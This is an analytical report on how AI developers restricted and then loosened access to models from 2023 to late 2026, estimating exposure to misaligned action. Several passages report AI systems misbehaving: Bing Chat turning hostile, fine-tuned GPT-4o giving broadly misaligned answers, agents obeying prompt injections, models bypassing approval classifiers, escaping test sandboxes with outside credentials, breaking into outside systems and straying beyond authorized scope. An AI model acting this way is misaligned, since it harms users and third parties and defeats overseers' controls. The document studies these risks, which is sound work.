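GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023 (*OpenAI Debuts GPT-4 Multi-Modal Generative AI Model With a Sense of Humor*, 2023). ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it immediately, up to a cap, while developers had to join a waitlist for the API. GPT-3 had also launched with a waitlist, but OpenAI gave a different reason this time. It said it would admit developers gradually "to balance capacity with demand" and would set the subscribers' cap according to demand and system performance. OpenAI had done much of its safety work before the launch, including six months of further training, and tests by more than 50 outside experts. It limited only image input to a single partner.

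On 6 July 2023, 114 days after GPT-4's release, OpenAI opened the model's API to all existing customers with a record of successful payments (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability*, 2023). It planned to admit new developers by the end of the month and then raise rate limits as computing capacity allowed (OpenAI, *GPT-4 API general availability*).

A limit caused by a chip shortage reduces exposure as much as a safety limit of the same size. But an analyst should expect it to end as soon as the developer has enough chips, because the developer has no reason to consult safety evidence first. Lifting it doesn't erode a safety commitment, since nobody made one, but it affects a risk estimate in the same way, raising E and leaving p unchanged. An analyst should forecast when the limit will end from the developer's plans for computing capacity, since its safety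 framework has little bearing on the timing.

The API waitlist also covered only one route to GPT-4. On launch day, Microsoft disclosed that its Bing search chatbot had already been running on a version of the model. An estimate based on the number of API customers would have missed all use through Bing.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. According to Okemwa, in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, conversations could be any length. Within days, journalists were publishing some very strange conversations with the chatbot. Prakash (2023) cites an exchange in which its replies became hostile after the user mentioned being a journalist. *Bing Unbound* describes a reply in which the chatbot claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams, and a conversation in which it declared its love for a New York Times reporter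 and insisted that his marriage was unhappy.

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week, that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering over a long session, and because the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought that the tone problem took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

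On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. To continue past five turns, a user had to start a new session, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. Microsoft estimated that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations contained 50 or more messages. The limit therefore affected few ordinary searches but prevented the long sessions that had gone wrong.

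Microsoft began raising the limits four days later. The last column of the table shows how many of a session's permitted turns came at or after the fifteenth turn, where Microsoft had located the problem.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Turns allowed from the 15th onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | 0 |
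| Before 8 March | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 0 |
| Between 8 and 25 March | 15 | 150 | 1 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | 6 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 16 |

Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, dates the first two steps, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* reports the two in late March. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reports the increase to eight. According to Digital Trends, the session limit then fell back to six for a time, which a Microsoft executive called a "regression", before rising to ten.

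Microsoft's reasons for raising the limits changed. When it introduced them, it said it would explore raising them. The first increase followed a backlash, described in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. In *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft said that many users wanted longer chats back, but it claimed no new safety result. On 8 March another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, attributed the increase to ten turns to "steady progress" in engineering. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* identifies one technical change, a system of tags that helped the model keep track of who had said what. This addressed the first of the two causes Microsoft had suggested.

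The early increases came quickly and in response to demand, but a limit of six or even ten turns still kept every session well short of 15. The important change came in late March, when the limit passed 15 turns and protection began to depend on the technical fixes. If Microsoft was right about where the trouble began, the session limit deserved nearly full credit against this behaviour in February and very little five weeks later. Microsoft did not publish failure rates for long sessions before and after the fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how far the per-use rate had fallen by then.

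The daily limit contributed much less than the session limit. Each new session started with an empty context, so ten sessions of five turns did not add up to one long conversation. An analyst who measured exposure in turns per day would have credited the wrong limit. The number of people with access was also growing, and in May Microsoft dropped the waitlist for Bing Chat.

The limits on Bing Chat are the closest early case to a restriction on misaligned behaviour, since neither Microsoft nor most users wanted the hostile replies. They differ in two ways from the cases that matter most for risk. Bing Chat could do almost nothing besides search the web and write replies, so the harm was limited to text. The failures were also easy to see, and reporters published them within days. A developer can adjust a limit by trial and error when each mistake is visible and does little harm, but it would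 get no such feedback from a rare or concealed misaligned action.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, lost its main restriction without any decision by Meta. The company announced the models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

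Meta could still decline new applications and ask websites to remove copies, but it could not recall the files. Meta had learned nothing new about the models' safety. Competitive pressure did not cause the restriction to lapse, and none of the theories about a developer's incentives would have predicted the date. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in a similar way six months earlier.

The chance of such a lapse depends on how many people hold the weights. If each recipient independently has a probability q of leaking them, the chance that at least one of n recipients does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, the chance is 1% with ten recipients and 39% with 500. Screening applicants can lower q, but each approval raises n. Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers avoids this problem, although theft or a careless employee could still expose them.

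After a leak, the developer can no longer measure exposure, because people run their copies on their own machines. Hardware is the main limit that remains, and in this case that limit weakened quickly. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Meta then chose to give up the approval system for the next generation, and in July 2023 it released the weights of Llama 2 for most commercial uses. That decision would have ended the restriction even if nobody had leaked the first models.

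### Opening models to fine-tuning

People who hold a model's weights can fine-tune it as they like, but customers of a hosted model can do so only if the developer offers the service. OpenAI mentioned training on a customer's own examples when it launched the GPT-3 API in 2020, and it opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to API developers generally in December 2021, a month after the API's waitlist ended.

OpenAI was slower to open fine-tuning for later models. In July 2023, when it opened the GPT-4 API to all paying customers, it was still working on "safely enabling" fine-tuning for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT. It opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023, began offering an experimental version for GPT-4 to selected customers that November, and opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to all paying developers on 20 August 2024. OpenAI replaced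 the outright restriction with screening of customers' training data for unsafe material. It has since continued to open fine-tuning one model at a time, including for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Because customers can have access to a model without being allowed to fine-tune it, an estimate for a current model has to start from that model's own terms.

Most loosening raises only exposure, but fine-tuning can raise the per-use rate too. Let f be the share of sessions that use fine-tuned versions, and suppose that their per-use rate is k times the original rate p. The expected number of harmful events is then

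N = pE(1 − f + kf).

If 1% of sessions use fine-tuned versions and their rate is 100 times higher, N almost doubles even though total use stays the same.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, give a reason to take a large k seriously. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect nearly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something broader from code that could harm an unsuspecting user.

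The 20% is not a per-use rate, because the researchers chose questions that brought out the effect and measured answers, while risk estimates depend on harmful actions. A customer with ordinary training data may see no effect. Still, the result means a customer could unintentionally make a model broadly misaligned through a narrow change. It also weakens the case for relying on a screen for dangerous subject matter, since training examples of this kind look like routine programming.

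Fine-tuning also makes a model's copies less alike. A harmful disposition might appear in only a few of thousands of customized versions, which limits the harm it can do, but each version is another chance for one to arise.

### Inferring causes from dates

Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. A developer's claim that a new safeguard allowed it to loosen a restriction can be true only if the safeguard came first. OpenAI's content filter did come before the end of the GPT-3 waitlist. But Microsoft announced the first increase in Bing Chat's limit on chat length while it was still working out how to restore longer chats, so a completed fix cannot explain that increase.

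The companies' motives are much harder to determine. Nearly all the stated reasons come from the companies that stood to gain from wider access, and a company can have several reasons at once. OpenAI gave both safety and revenue as reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. When a better filter, a rival product and a million people on a waitlist are all reasons to widen access, a company can mention only the filter and still be telling the truth. The order of public announcements can't show whether the company would have waited without the filter, though internal documents might.

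It is equally uncertain what would have happened if the restrictions had stayed. Other groups could already build models like GPT-2, so a longer delay by OpenAI might have changed little. A permanent five-turn limit on Bing Chat would have prevented long conversations there, but some users would have moved to other chatbots.

Well-known cases overstate how often restrictions lapse, because companies announce that they have lifted a restriction but rarely that they have kept one for another year. The ban on imitating public figures, for example, is easy to overlook even though it outlasted DALL·E 2's waitlist. The durations are also not directly comparable. GPT-3's waitlist lasted 525 days and was partly a safety measure, while GPT-4's lasted 114 days and rationed computing capacity, so the difference is not evidence that OpenAI had become less careful. Estimating a typical duration requires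 a broader and more systematic sample.

GPT-2 and DALL·E 2 could not send an email, run a program or spend money, so even a clean record after a restriction ended would be little evidence about misaligned action.

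## Release histories of agents and restricted frontier models

From late 2024, developers began to offer agents that could send email, run programs and spend money. They widened access by admitting more users and by letting the agents do more without approval. In 2026 developers also held back some of their most capable models, at first because the models were so good at hacking and later because some did not reliably stay within their limits.

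### Agents that act on computers

Anthropic released computer use to API developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. The feature let its model Claude operate a computer by viewing screenshots, moving a cursor and typing. Anthropic advised, but did not require, developers to run it in an isolated virtual machine, keep it away from sensitive data and begin with low-risk tasks.

OpenAI started with fewer users and firmer limits. It launched Operator, its browser agent, on 23 January 2025 for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse bank transfers. In February it opened Operator to Pro subscribers in several other countries. On 17 July, 175 days after Operator's launch, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which could also run code, and included subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Plus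 subscribers could send it 40 messages a month and Pro subscribers 400. OpenAI thus expanded both the user group and what the agent could do on the same day, but kept the confirmation step. As a precaution, it also turned on its strongest safeguards against biological misuse.

Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's own browser, is closer to a textbook staged release. On 26 August 2025 Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan. The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email, where the user never sees them. An agent that obeys them acts against both its user and its developer, so prompt injection resembles misaligned action more than ordinary misuse does. In Anthropic's tests, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them.

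Anthropic opened access to all Max subscribers on 24 November, when it reported an attack success rate of about 1% with a new model, and to all paying subscribers on 18 December. The two tests used different attacks, so the drop from 11.2% to about 1% doesn't reliably measure the improvement, but Anthropic had the better result when it widened access, as the benign reading requires. Total risk may still have risen. If the success rate fell elevenfold while the number of users rose a hundredfold, the expected number of successful attacks would rise about ninefold.

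Coding agents went further and dropped the approval step for many actions. When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, it asked before editing a file or running a command, although users could turn these requests off. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, launched that April, had a fully automatic mode that let the agent act without approval but cut off the network and confined it to one folder. In March 2026, partly because users were approving most requests anyway, Anthropic added an auto mode to Claude Code in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and stops those it rates as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a model released that September could still sometimes bypass both approvals and the auto-mode classifier in tests.

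Automatic approval can raise or lower risk. Suppose that a user who approves each action stops 60% of the harmful ones, and that the classifier stops 80%. Switching to the classifier halves the share of harmful actions that get through. But the agent no longer has to wait for approval, so its owner may run it for three times as many hours, and the expected number of harmful actions that get through would then rise by half. The result depends on how carefully the user was checking before and how much more work the agent does afterwards.

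### The limited release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. All were to use the model for defensive work. Anthropic says in the system card, its published account of the model's tests, that it withheld general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities.

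Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself more widely, but it hoped to offer models of the same class to all users once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would try those safeguards first on a less capable model. Anthropic set no test score for this condition, so it would decide for itself when the condition had been met. The condition concerned misuse and did not require any finding about what the model might do on its own during an ordinary task.

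| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Cyber and biology limits | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations | Defensive security work only | Hacking ability found in tests |
| Early June | About 200 organizations | Defensive security work only | Planned growth of the programme |
| 9 June | General release, as Fable 5 | Classifiers block most requests in both fields | New classifiers, and probably competition |
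| 12 June | No customers | None needed | Government order after a reported bypass |
| 1 July | General release again | Cyber block slightly wider than before | New classifier and government consent |
| 7 August | No change | Everyday biology and medical questions allowed | Retrained classifier, after complaints |
| 1 September | No change, with Fable 5.1 | Finding software flaws allowed, exploiting them blocked | Customer feedback and new classifiers |
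| 6 October | Three tiers of access for verified security staff | Looser for approved users only | Earlier plan for wider vetted access |
| 9 November | No change, with Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | New version with revised safeguards |

General release came 63 days after the limited release. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had planned wide access for February 2026 and delayed it by four months to build protection against misuse.

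The documents from April support the reason he gave, because Anthropic wrote them before anyone knew how long the delay would be. The length of the delay is harder to confirm. *Claude Mythos Preview*, by hugobowne, dates the first internal deployment of an early version to 24 February. A general release that month would have left at most four days for testing, which is hardly enough for a new model. Perhaps Anthropic had planned the date before the model was finished, and some of the delay may have had other causes. The model released in June was also a successor to Mythos Preview, at less than half the price. For a risk estimate, the safest figure for the delay is the 63 days in which outside organizations were using a finished model that the public could not buy.

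### General release as Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguard classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 went to existing partners without the cyber restrictions. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Another classifier screens for distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

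Evidence supported these safeguards. Paid outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on the problem. This fits the condition it had set in April.

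There were commercial motives too. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards in order to release the model as soon as it safely could. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) quotes Chris Boehm, an executive at another security company, who had no inside knowledge of the decision but thought the release was partly a competitive move to be first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) simply notes how quickly Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Competition may explain why Anthropic put so much effort into finishing the safeguards by June, but that doesn't mean it would have released the model without them.

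The release kept much of the protection against misuse, because the dangerous subjects stayed closed to the public. But it ended the cap on customers, which had provided nearly all the reduction in exposure to misaligned action. Anyone who paid could now use an agent that might delete a company's files while tidying its code. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5. Removing the classifiers altogether would therefore have increased the number of sessions that ran entirely on the new model by only about 5%.

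Anthropic's published automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale. This is a reason to expect a similar rate of misaligned behaviour per use on similar tasks. It is weaker evidence about the longer tasks that attracted customers to the new model, and Anthropic advertised that Fable 5 could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model.

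Limited computing capacity was a separate reason for restricting access. Anthropic included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to buy credits to use it. The company promised to restore the model to the plans when it had enough capacity. As with GPT-4's waitlist, an analyst should expect such a limit to end when more chips arrive.

Anthropic changed one safeguard because of a public outcry. Fable 5 initially gave weaker help to people developing large language models, without notifying them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon apologized and made the intervention visible, but kept the limit itself. Willison welcomed the change but wished the company had gone further.

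### Suspension by the US government

On 12 June, three days after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models would need export licences, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The requirement covered every location outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

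The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its classifiers and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing special about the model. Older and weaker models that Anthropic tested, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

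Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, for users the government had approved, which suggests that officials trusted vetting more than classifiers.

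The public went without the model for 19 days. If use had otherwise been constant over the first year, the suspension would have removed about 5% of that year's exposure. Its lasting benefit depends on the new classifier, which addresses misuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. This is relevant to misalignment risk because it limited the developer's internal use, which almost no other restriction on release has done.

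The government's restriction on Fable was over on 30 June, but its intervention limited access to Mythos for longer. Before the order, Anthropic's partner programme had extended to more than 15 countries. On 1 September the newest Mythos model was still available only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic was consulting the government about admitting others.

### Narrower safeguards and more verified users

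After July, no restriction limited how many people could use Fable, and Anthropic began changing what it would do for them, starting with biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology questions at launch because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August, a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to the older model by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but Fable 5 still did not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design.

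The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described this as loosening the guardrails, whereas Anthropic described it as reducing false alarms. Both descriptions are partly right. A classifier that gets better at telling a blood test from a weapon can block fewer requests without reducing protection. But Anthropic had said in June that it blocked some harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin. A weak jailbreak might get past the classifier's boundary and still reach only harmless material. Moving the boundary closer to the dangerous requests removes some of that margin, even if every newly allowed request is harmless.

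Anthropic next loosened a restriction at issue in the June dispute. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it allowed the public to use the model to find software flaws, though still not to write exploits for them. The Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get much of this help, and Fable 5 had returned 62 days earlier with a classifier to block it. Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the change, since it had shown in June that weaker models could find the flaws in the Amazon report. Customers had also complained, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the release as an answer to such concerns. The evidence about weaker models was already available in June, so the timing suggests that customers' complaints, or the end of the government's scrutiny, helped decide when Anthropic acted.

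Anthropic also relaxed its data storage rule. In June it had required 30-day storage for all traffic on models of this class. From September, it let eligible business customers use Fable without any storage by Anthropic until a replacement system was ready, which would run automated checks on data kept in the customer's own cloud. In November the replacement was still in a private test with a few customers, and other eligible customers continued without storage. Classifiers still checked requests as they arrived, but Anthropic could no longer search those customers' past sessions for patterns. This matters for misaligned action as well as misuse, because an investigator may recognize the first signs only after seeing several incidents.

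On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals looser cyber safeguards, and divided it into three tiers. The original Mythos partners moved into the Specialized Access tier. Each organization still needed individual approval, but any qualified one could now apply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* notes that business customers outside the programme could also use the restricted model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Claude Security narrows what the model does, but a count of approved organizations would miss this use, much as a count of GPT-4's API customers missed its use through Bing.

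Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). In early testing it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Cyber interventions had already fallen by about 60% with Fable 5.1. Anthropic measured the two cyber reductions on different sets of products, but if they could be combined, only about one in six of the cyber interventions at launch would remain. Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research stayed blocked.

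Anthropic says that the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. The number of blocks isn't enough to tell whether this is true. Suppose the old version blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, and the new version blocks only 450 of the same requests. Protection is unchanged if the 550 requests no longer blocked were all harmless, but if they were a random sample of the 1,000, about 28 dangerous requests would now get through. To find out which happened, testers would have to run the same attacks against both versions and compare how often the attacks succeed and how much work they take.

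None of these changes had much effect on exposure to misaligned action, since the classifiers had affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Lower prices probably mattered more. The standard price of a Mythos-class model fell from $25 per million input tokens (the units of text customers pay for) in the limited release to $10 in June and $8 in November. People also began using the model differently. Mediasat describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days to build an operating system. An analyst who counts sessions might record this as one session, although it amounted to at least 192,000 agent-hours if all the agents ran throughout.

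Some evidence suggests that the per-use rate fell during the same period. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The Fable versions share these underlying models. If the rate in ordinary use had fallen in the same proportion, exposure could have grown about twelvefold between June and November without raising the expected number of such events.

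That is a large assumption, because most customers do not give an agent tasks that it can complete only by breaking out. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The timing is also a problem, since the largest increase in access came in June, with the model that did worst on this test.

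### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI made its first restricted release of the summer at the Trump administration's request. On 26 June, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers approved by the government. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold and objected to this kind of government process as a long-term default. It expected broader access within weeks, and it opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted release.

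An executive order signed earlier that month had created a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An analyst could have used that period as a rough guide to how long the limit would last. But neither side had published a test the model had to pass, so the end of the limit was by itself little evidence of safety. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, criticized the administration for deciding company by company who got access, without a law or a settled process.

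On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations. *Path to Astra* identified it as OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would get access over the following days. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, while OpenAI kept looser access for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak. As with Fable 5, the developer released the model to the public but restricted its use in a dangerous field, though this time the limit on which customers had access was due to last only days.

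Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is the clearest case in this history of a developer tightening access because of a model's own misaligned actions. OpenAI did release a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

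GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after that report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes quality and price, with standard rates 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. API customers and subscribers to several ChatGPT plans, including Plus, could use the model the day it was announced. Yet InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model had the Critical rating for cybersecurity and was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI added monitoring and stricter filters. According to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), the company was also working to expand Daybreak.

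Competition had increased in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) notes that Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a general index at a lower price. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. A company cannot prepare a flagship model in eight days, so the rival's release could at most have affected the final date. It matters more whether GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within its authorized scope in the tests that its predecessor had failed. If it did, the evidence supported the release. If OpenAI mainly added filters for dangerous requests, it had not dealt with the reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

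Limited access lasted 63 days for Mythos, 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a few days for GPT-6 Astra and zero for GPT-6.2 Astra. Four releases by two companies are too few to establish a trend, and a government set one of the periods. But they show that an analyst in late 2026 could not assume that a model rated more dangerous would have its access limited for longer. Developers increasingly relied on classifiers instead of limiting who could use a model.

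### Pauses, resellers and models kept internal

The strongest tightening of restrictions in 2026 applied to the developers' own work. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, from August, reports that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepared its latest models for deployment. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

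OpenAI announced a second, broader pause in September, suspending all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a Press Trust of India report, links the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI must have resumed at least some of the suspended work in under eight weeks, because the GPT-6.2 Astra results it published on 17 November came partly from tests in which the model used tools.

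In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during misconfigured tests. It then halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Exame (2026) reports that it also suspended part of the testing that gave models internet access, and postponed a step in training a new model to strengthen safety.

Incidents prompted most of these pauses, and the developers acted within weeks. At least after these serious and public incidents, the companies became more cautious, whereas Rasmussen's theory of drift would suggest that staff get used to anomalies. The incidents happened during training and testing, so a risk estimate that counted only customer sessions would have given them a probability of zero.

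Developers also tightened the rules for intermediaries. From 20 November, OpenAI required third-party services that connect users directly to its models to get its approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. On 12 November, Anthropic's clarified ban on use by companies controlled by people or organizations in unsupported regions took effect. Neither change followed a publicly named incident. Both help keep bans on users effective by making them harder to get around through a reseller or a subsidiary.

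By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering more lasting restrictions, including keeping future models inside the laboratories and halting the training of still more advanced ones, according to an Axios investigation relayed by Exame. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions described the companies' unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Neither company had adopted such a policy for its whole next generation of models, and OpenAI began releasing another version of GPT-6.2 Sol on 23 November.

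Employees can still use an internal model heavily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned an internal model newer than the one Anthropic had just released. Such a model may have access to the company's code and training systems, which few customers' agents could reach. Gan's race model predicts this situation. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system within the company does not eliminate the risk. An analyst should therefore lower the customer part of the exposure term for an unreleased model and estimate the internal part separately, since it may be rising.

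## What developers' written commitments show

Developers date their safety frameworks and usage policies, so outsiders can check successive versions for time inconsistency, but the wording is often too vague to be sure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34% (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Measures against loss of control were among the least developed parts of the frameworks. The study scored documents rather than conduct, so a company with a poor framework may still behave carefully.

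### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version dropped that scale and lets OpenAI release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) presented the new version as a relaxation and reported that safety experts were split over it. The two release rules differ less than they appear to, because both judge the risk after safeguards.

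A new clause about competitors was a bigger change. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that a reckless release elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

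That reasoning is stronger for misuse than for misaligned action. If a competitor's model will explain an attack to anyone, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. But a misaligned agent does its damage wherever it is running. If two companies each run 100 million sessions a year, with the same rate of harmful events per session, they should expect twice as many harmful events in total as one company alone. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add to that total, unless its customers would otherwise have run the same tasks on the competitor's model.

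A competitor's release can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The clause's duty to announce an adjustment does not apply to this ordinary judgment. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

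The first framework tracked "model autonomy" alongside biology and cybersecurity, but the 2025 version also narrowed this category to AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and resist shutdown to a list of research topics, saying its accounts of how these could cause harm were not mature enough. This lowered the priority of some of the most important pathways to misaligned action. OpenAI partly offsets this by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has long-range autonomy and is rated High or Critical in a tracked field.

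The framework also covers some loosening of restrictions. It requires OpenAI to reassess a model when a significant change in deployment conditions makes the earlier assessment inapplicable, such as fine-tuning, the release of weights or major new features. The examples do not include a large increase in the number of customers, although the advisory group could decide that it counts. The framework lists vetting of users as a safeguard against malicious people, and restricted permissions as a safeguard against a misaligned model. An analyst therefore cannot assume that OpenAI will reassess misalignment risk when it removes a cap on customers.

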